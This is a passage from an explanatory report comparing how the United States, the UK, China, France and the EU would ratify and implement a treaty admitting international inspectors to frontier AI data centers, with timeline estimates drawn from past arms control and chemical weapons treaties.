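| South Korea | Constitution, Article 60 | National Assembly | Simple majority, with at least half the members present | None | Usually |
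| Canada | Royal prerogative and a 2008 government policy | Nobody has to | None | 21 sitting days in the House of Commons | Yes |
| India | Constitution, Articles 73 and 253 | Nobody has to | None | None | Yes |

The countries differ much more in who approves the treaty than in whether they need a law to carry it out. India's government can ratify a treaty alone, but Parliament had to pass a Chemical Weapons Convention Act in 2000 before inspectors had a firm right to enter private factories. France and South Korea also need legislation, even though a ratified treaty becomes part of their domestic law, because treaties rarely specify which court issues a warrant or how large a fine a company must pay for refusing to admit inspectors.

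In Japan, if the lower house approves a treaty and the upper house does nothing for 30 days, the lower house's decision stands. An opposition party that controls only the upper house therefore can't hold up a treaty indefinitely, whereas a minority of US senators can.

The EU has an additional problem, because a treaty on frontier models would overlap with the AI Act. When an international agreement could affect common EU rules, the EU alone may have the power to conclude it, and member states can then join only with its permission. France, for example, might sign a treaty and then have to argue in Brussels over whether it had the right to. The EU and its member states could both join, as they have done with many agreements, but France's participation would then require votes in the European Parliament, the Council and the French parliament.

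Unlike most of the other legislatures, the European Parliament has recently rejected important agreements. In 2012 it voted 478 to 39 against a treaty on counterfeit goods. In 2010 it rejected one that gave American investigators access to European bank transfer data, mainly because the agreement protected Europeans' privacy poorly, and it approved a revised version five months later. The delay produced somewhat better safeguards, which a legislature with no vote could not have demanded so easily.

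### Three ways for the United States to join

Suppose a US president signs an agreement that admits inspectors to large data centers, and a developer in Virginia refuses to let them in. Whether the government could force the developer to admit them would depend on how the president had brought the country into the agreement.

#### A treaty

The president can send the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee studies it and usually holds hearings, and the majority leader decides when the full Senate considers it. Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1, will be majority leader from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. If two-thirds of the senators present vote to consent, the president can ratify the treaty.

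If all 100 senators voted, the treaty would need 67 votes, so the 56 Democrats would have to stay united and find at least 11 more. If only 90 voted, it would need 60. When the Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, President Obama's party and its two allied independents had 58 seats and persuaded 13 Republicans to join them. A Republican president might find 11 Republicans more easily, because they would be supporting their own party's leader.

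The Senate sometimes rejects treaties. It voted down the nuclear test ban in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and in 2012 a United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people received 61 votes to 38, five short of the 66 it needed. Far more often, the Senate leaves a treaty waiting without a vote. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has been before it since 1994. Treaties don't lapse with each Congress as bills do, so senators elected in 2028 could still vote on an AI treaty that failed to win enough support in 2027.

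Ratification alone probably wouldn't help the inspectors in Virginia. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned a treaty-based ruling by the International Court of Justice that required American courts to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor Bush's instruction was enforceable in American courts without a law from Congress.

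Even if drafters tried to write an AI treaty so that courts would apply it directly, it couldn't create criminal penalties or spend public money without Congress. Senators have also usually insisted on a separate law for inspections of private premises, and the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention took 18 months. Until Congress passed a law for the AI treaty, the Virginia developer could refuse to admit inspectors, which would put the United States in breach.

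#### An ordinary law

The president could instead ask both chambers of Congress to approve the agreement by passing a law. Such an agreement binds the country internationally just as a treaty does. Congress approved the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico this way in January 2020, and an interim agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear missiles in 1972.

With the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold for bills, the 56 Democrats would need four other senators instead of 11. The disability convention, which got 61 votes, would have cleared this threshold. Congress can also promise in advance to vote quickly and without amendments, as it often has for trade agreements. A simple majority of the Senate is then enough.

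The greater advantage is that the same law can approve the agreement and order companies to admit the inspectors. If the Virginia developer refused, the government could go to a judge the next day with a statute authorizing the visit. Congress could also put the rules on warrants, trade secrets and fines in that bill, which would avoid the long wait for implementing legislation.

Senators may see this route as a way around the Constitution's two-thirds requirement. In 2002 the two most senior members of the Foreign Relations Committee, Democrat Joe Biden and Republican Jesse Helms, insisted that the Bush administration submit its nuclear agreement with Russia as a treaty, and it did. Presidents have long sent most major arms control agreements to the Senate. But a 1961 law explicitly allows the president to agree to significant limits on American weapons by treaty or with the approval of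 an act of Congress. AI inspections of private companies also resemble commercial regulation at least as much as disarmament.

#### The president's authority alone

The fastest option is an agreement that the president makes without asking Congress. President Obama used it to join the Paris Agreement on climate change in September 2016, less than five months after the United States signed it. President Trump later took the United States out, President Biden put it back in, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. An AI inspectorate that had to leave and return each time the presidency changed parties would lose experienced staff and much of its knowledge of the companies.

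A president could use this authority to open the government's own supercomputers to inspectors, but the Virginia developer could legally refuse to admit them. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's*, inspectors without the owner's consent would need a statute authorizing the inspection, which the president can't enact alone. The president could still persuade companies to cooperate, as Trump did with the White House accord.

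A president might also claim authority under an existing law. In 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether the act authorized that requirement. Using the act to admit foreign inspectors would stretch it further, and a developer that sued would have a good chance of persuading a judge to suspend the inspections during the case.

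Even if Congress approved the treaty, a later president might be able to withdraw from it and end the inspections. Trump withdrew from two arms control treaties in his first term without asking the Senate, which had approved both. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could put the same restriction in a law on AI inspections, but the courts have not decided whether such restrictions are constitutional.

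### The British 21-day rule

In the UK, the government lays a signed treaty before Parliament with an explanatory memorandum. Parliament then has 21 sitting days (days on which both Houses meet) to object. The government may ratify if neither House passes a resolution against ratification in that time, which is a form of deemed consent.

For example, if ministers laid an AI treaty on Monday, June 7, 2027, and both Houses met from Monday to Thursday every week, the period would end on July 13. If they laid it in mid-July instead, the period would last into the autumn, because days in the summer recess would not count.

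The House of Commons has more power over treaties than the House of Lords. If the Commons objects, a minister can explain why the government still wants to ratify, which starts another 21 sitting days in which the Commons can object again. In theory, the Commons could block a treaty forever this way. If only the Lords object, the government can ratify after giving its reasons.

The Commons has apparently never used this power since the rule became law in 2010. The Lords first used it in January 2024, when they voted 214 to 171 to delay a treaty under which the UK would send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The government ratified the treaty three months later. The Commons hasn't objected to a treaty partly because the government usually has a majority there. The government also controls most of the timetable, so MPs who oppose a treaty may not get a debate before the 21 days run out.

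Parliament has more influence through the law that implements a treaty. A treaty does not itself change UK law, and governments normally wait to ratify until any necessary legislation is in place. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and the government ratified the convention the next month. An AI inspection bill would have to go through committees in both Houses, where members could amend the inspectors' powers line by line. British approval would therefore probably take longer than the 21-day rule alone requires.

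### China's Standing Committee

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's parliament, decides whether to ratify a treaty. The full Congress meets once a year, and the committee exercises most of its powers between those meetings. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The State Council, China's cabinet, sends the treaty to the committee, and if more than half of all its members vote in favor, the president ratifies it.

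China's State Council can approve less important agreements alone, but an AI inspection treaty would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, because the 1990 treaty law requires the committee to decide on any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese laws. The laws on state secrets and data security restrict what companies may show to foreigners, and an inspector who copied a model's weights or read its training records could easily violate them.

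The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress is not known to have voted down any treaty. The Communist Party leadership settles important questions before the committee meets, so a treaty without the leadership's support would never come to a vote. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, in 1998, but has ratified neither. The American Senate also rejected the test ban, but outsiders can see how each senator voted, whereas they can learn little about who is responsible for China's delay.

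When the leadership wants a treaty, the committee can act quickly. It approved the Paris Agreement on September 3, 2016, 134 days after China signed it. But a quick vote without open disagreement is weak evidence of how inspectors would be treated in a Chinese data center. A US company could challenge an inspection in court, which might delay it, and other governments could follow the case. A Chinese company would rarely defy its government, whether officials ordered it to admit inspectors or privately told it not to.

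### Four governments sign on June 1, 2027

Suppose that the United States, China, the UK and France sign an AI treaty on June 1, 2027. The treaty lets an international agency's inspectors enter large data centers and test the models there, and it requires each country to admit them as soon as that country has ratified the treaty and passed any law it needs. Suppose also that the EU allows France to take part by itself.

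The Chemical Weapons Convention is an unusually good comparison because all four countries signed it on the same day, January 13, 1993. The table shows how long each country took to complete its last legislative step and what the same pace would mean for the AI treaty, with a faster estimate in the final column.

| Country | Last legislative step on the chemical convention | Days after signing | Same pace from June 1, 2027 | Faster estimate |
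|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Chemical Weapons Act, April 3, 1996 | 1,176 | August 2030 | March 2028 |
| China | Standing Committee's approval, December 30, 1996 | 1,447 | May 2031 | Late October 2027 |
| France | Law on applying the convention, June 17, 1998 | 1,981 | November 2032 | June 2028 |
| United States | Implementing act, October 21, 1998 | 2,107 | March 2033 | July 2028 |

If countries moved as slowly as they did on the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors would enter British data centers first and American ones last, more than two and a half years later. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the convention did not take effect until April 1997 and governments had little reason to hurry before then. But even measured from that date, France and the United States were both more than a year late.

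The faster estimate for China assumes that the Standing Committee takes as long as it did over the Paris Agreement, which would take it to October 13, and then acts at its next regular meeting. It also assumes that the State Council has its rules for companies ready by then, as it did for the chemical industry in the 1990s. The UK estimate allows six months for an inspection bill introduced in September 2027.

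France can approve a treaty quickly when nobody objects. Its parliament authorized ratification of the Paris Agreement less than two months after the signing, but that agreement did not give anyone the right to enter a company. France ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does give inspectors that right, in March 1995 but did not pass the law implementing it until 1998. The estimate of June 2028 allows a year for both the ratification law and the implementing law, which would require much better preparation than last time. A new French president will also have taken office only a few weeks before the signing, and might want to review an agreement that a predecessor negotiated.

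The estimate for the United States is based on the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which became law 425 days after the three countries signed it. House Democrats used part of that time to negotiate changes to the signed text, and might do the same with an AI treaty. The same interval from June 1, 2027 ends on July 30, 2028. If Congress missed that date by six months, a new president and Senate would be in office.

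The estimates for the UK, France and the United States are too close to show the order in which they would approve the treaty. China would plausibly approve it first if its leaders wanted it. The other three might then wait to see whether Chinese inspections were genuine, or China might refuse to admit inspectors until American data centers were open to them too. To prevent this, the treaty could require inspections to begin in all four countries on the same day, but then none could begin until the slowest legislature had approved the treaty.

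### What New START would change

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about ten months from signing to entry into force. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it on April 8, 2010, and Obama sent it to the Senate five weeks later. The Senate consented on December 22. Both houses of the Russian parliament approved it in January 2011, and it took effect on February 5. It expired in February 2026.

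On New START's schedule, the Senate would consent to an AI treaty on February 14, 2028, and the treaty would take effect on March 30, four months before the estimate based on an ordinary law. But New START inspectors visited the two governments' missile, bomber and submarine bases, so Congress did not have to pass a law for private companies. If Congress took as long to pass an AI inspection law as it did to pass the one for chemical weapons, the law would come in August 2029. The Virginia developer would then have to admit inspectors a year later than if Congress had approved everything in one law.

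Congress could avoid the gap by passing the inspection law while the Senate considered the treaty. The fastest route to American data centers would then follow the New START schedule, and inspectors might enter them before they entered French ones. New START also had some advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The Senate had approved several similar treaties, and the United States and Russia already had trained inspectors, whereas nobody has yet agreed on what an AI inspector should measure.

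### Inspections before ratification

Governments can also start applying a treaty before their legislatures have finished approving it. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, allows countries to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally until it takes effect, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating countries agree to it separately. The United States and France have never joined the Convention, but they can still accept a clause on provisional application in a particular treaty.

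Countries have let inspectors start work before a treaty formally took effect. The breakup of the Soviet Union delayed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe because several new countries still had to ratify it. The members decided to apply it provisionally from July 17, 1992, and inspectors began visiting military sites almost four months before it formally took effect on November 9.

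If the four governments did the same and allowed 60 days for exchanging lists of inspectors, the first visits could take place on July 31, 2027. That would be about three months before even the fast estimate for China, and almost a year before the one for the United States. How much the inspectors would see depends on the country:

- In the United States, the president could open government sites but would need a private developer's consent for anything else.
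- In the UK, the 21-day rule applies only to ratification, so ministers could start at once at government sites. Private developers could refuse until Parliament passed a law.
- In China, officials could probably arrange visits to private companies as well, since few would refuse a request from the government.
- In France, guidance that the prime minister issued in 1997 tells ministries not to apply an agreement provisionally if it needs parliament's approval or affects the rights of private individuals or companies. An AI inspection treaty would do both.

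France would therefore probably be last, unless its government set the guidance aside. In the other three countries, early inspections would mostly cover sites where frontier developers do little of their training. These inspections would still be useful practice, because inspectors could find out on a government supercomputer whether their methods for copying and testing a model worked before using them in front of a company's lawyers.

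Provisional application can create binding obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion under the treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A government that admitted AI inspectors under a provisionally applied treaty could likewise owe compensation if an inspector leaked a developer's secrets, even if its legislature had never approved the treaty.

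Legislators may resent this and vote against the treaty. The EU started applying its bank data agreement with the United States on February 1, 2010, without waiting for the European Parliament's consent. Parliament rejected the agreement ten days later, and American investigators lost their access under it. A government can usually end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, so AI inspectors who had started work in July could be out of the country by the end of the year.
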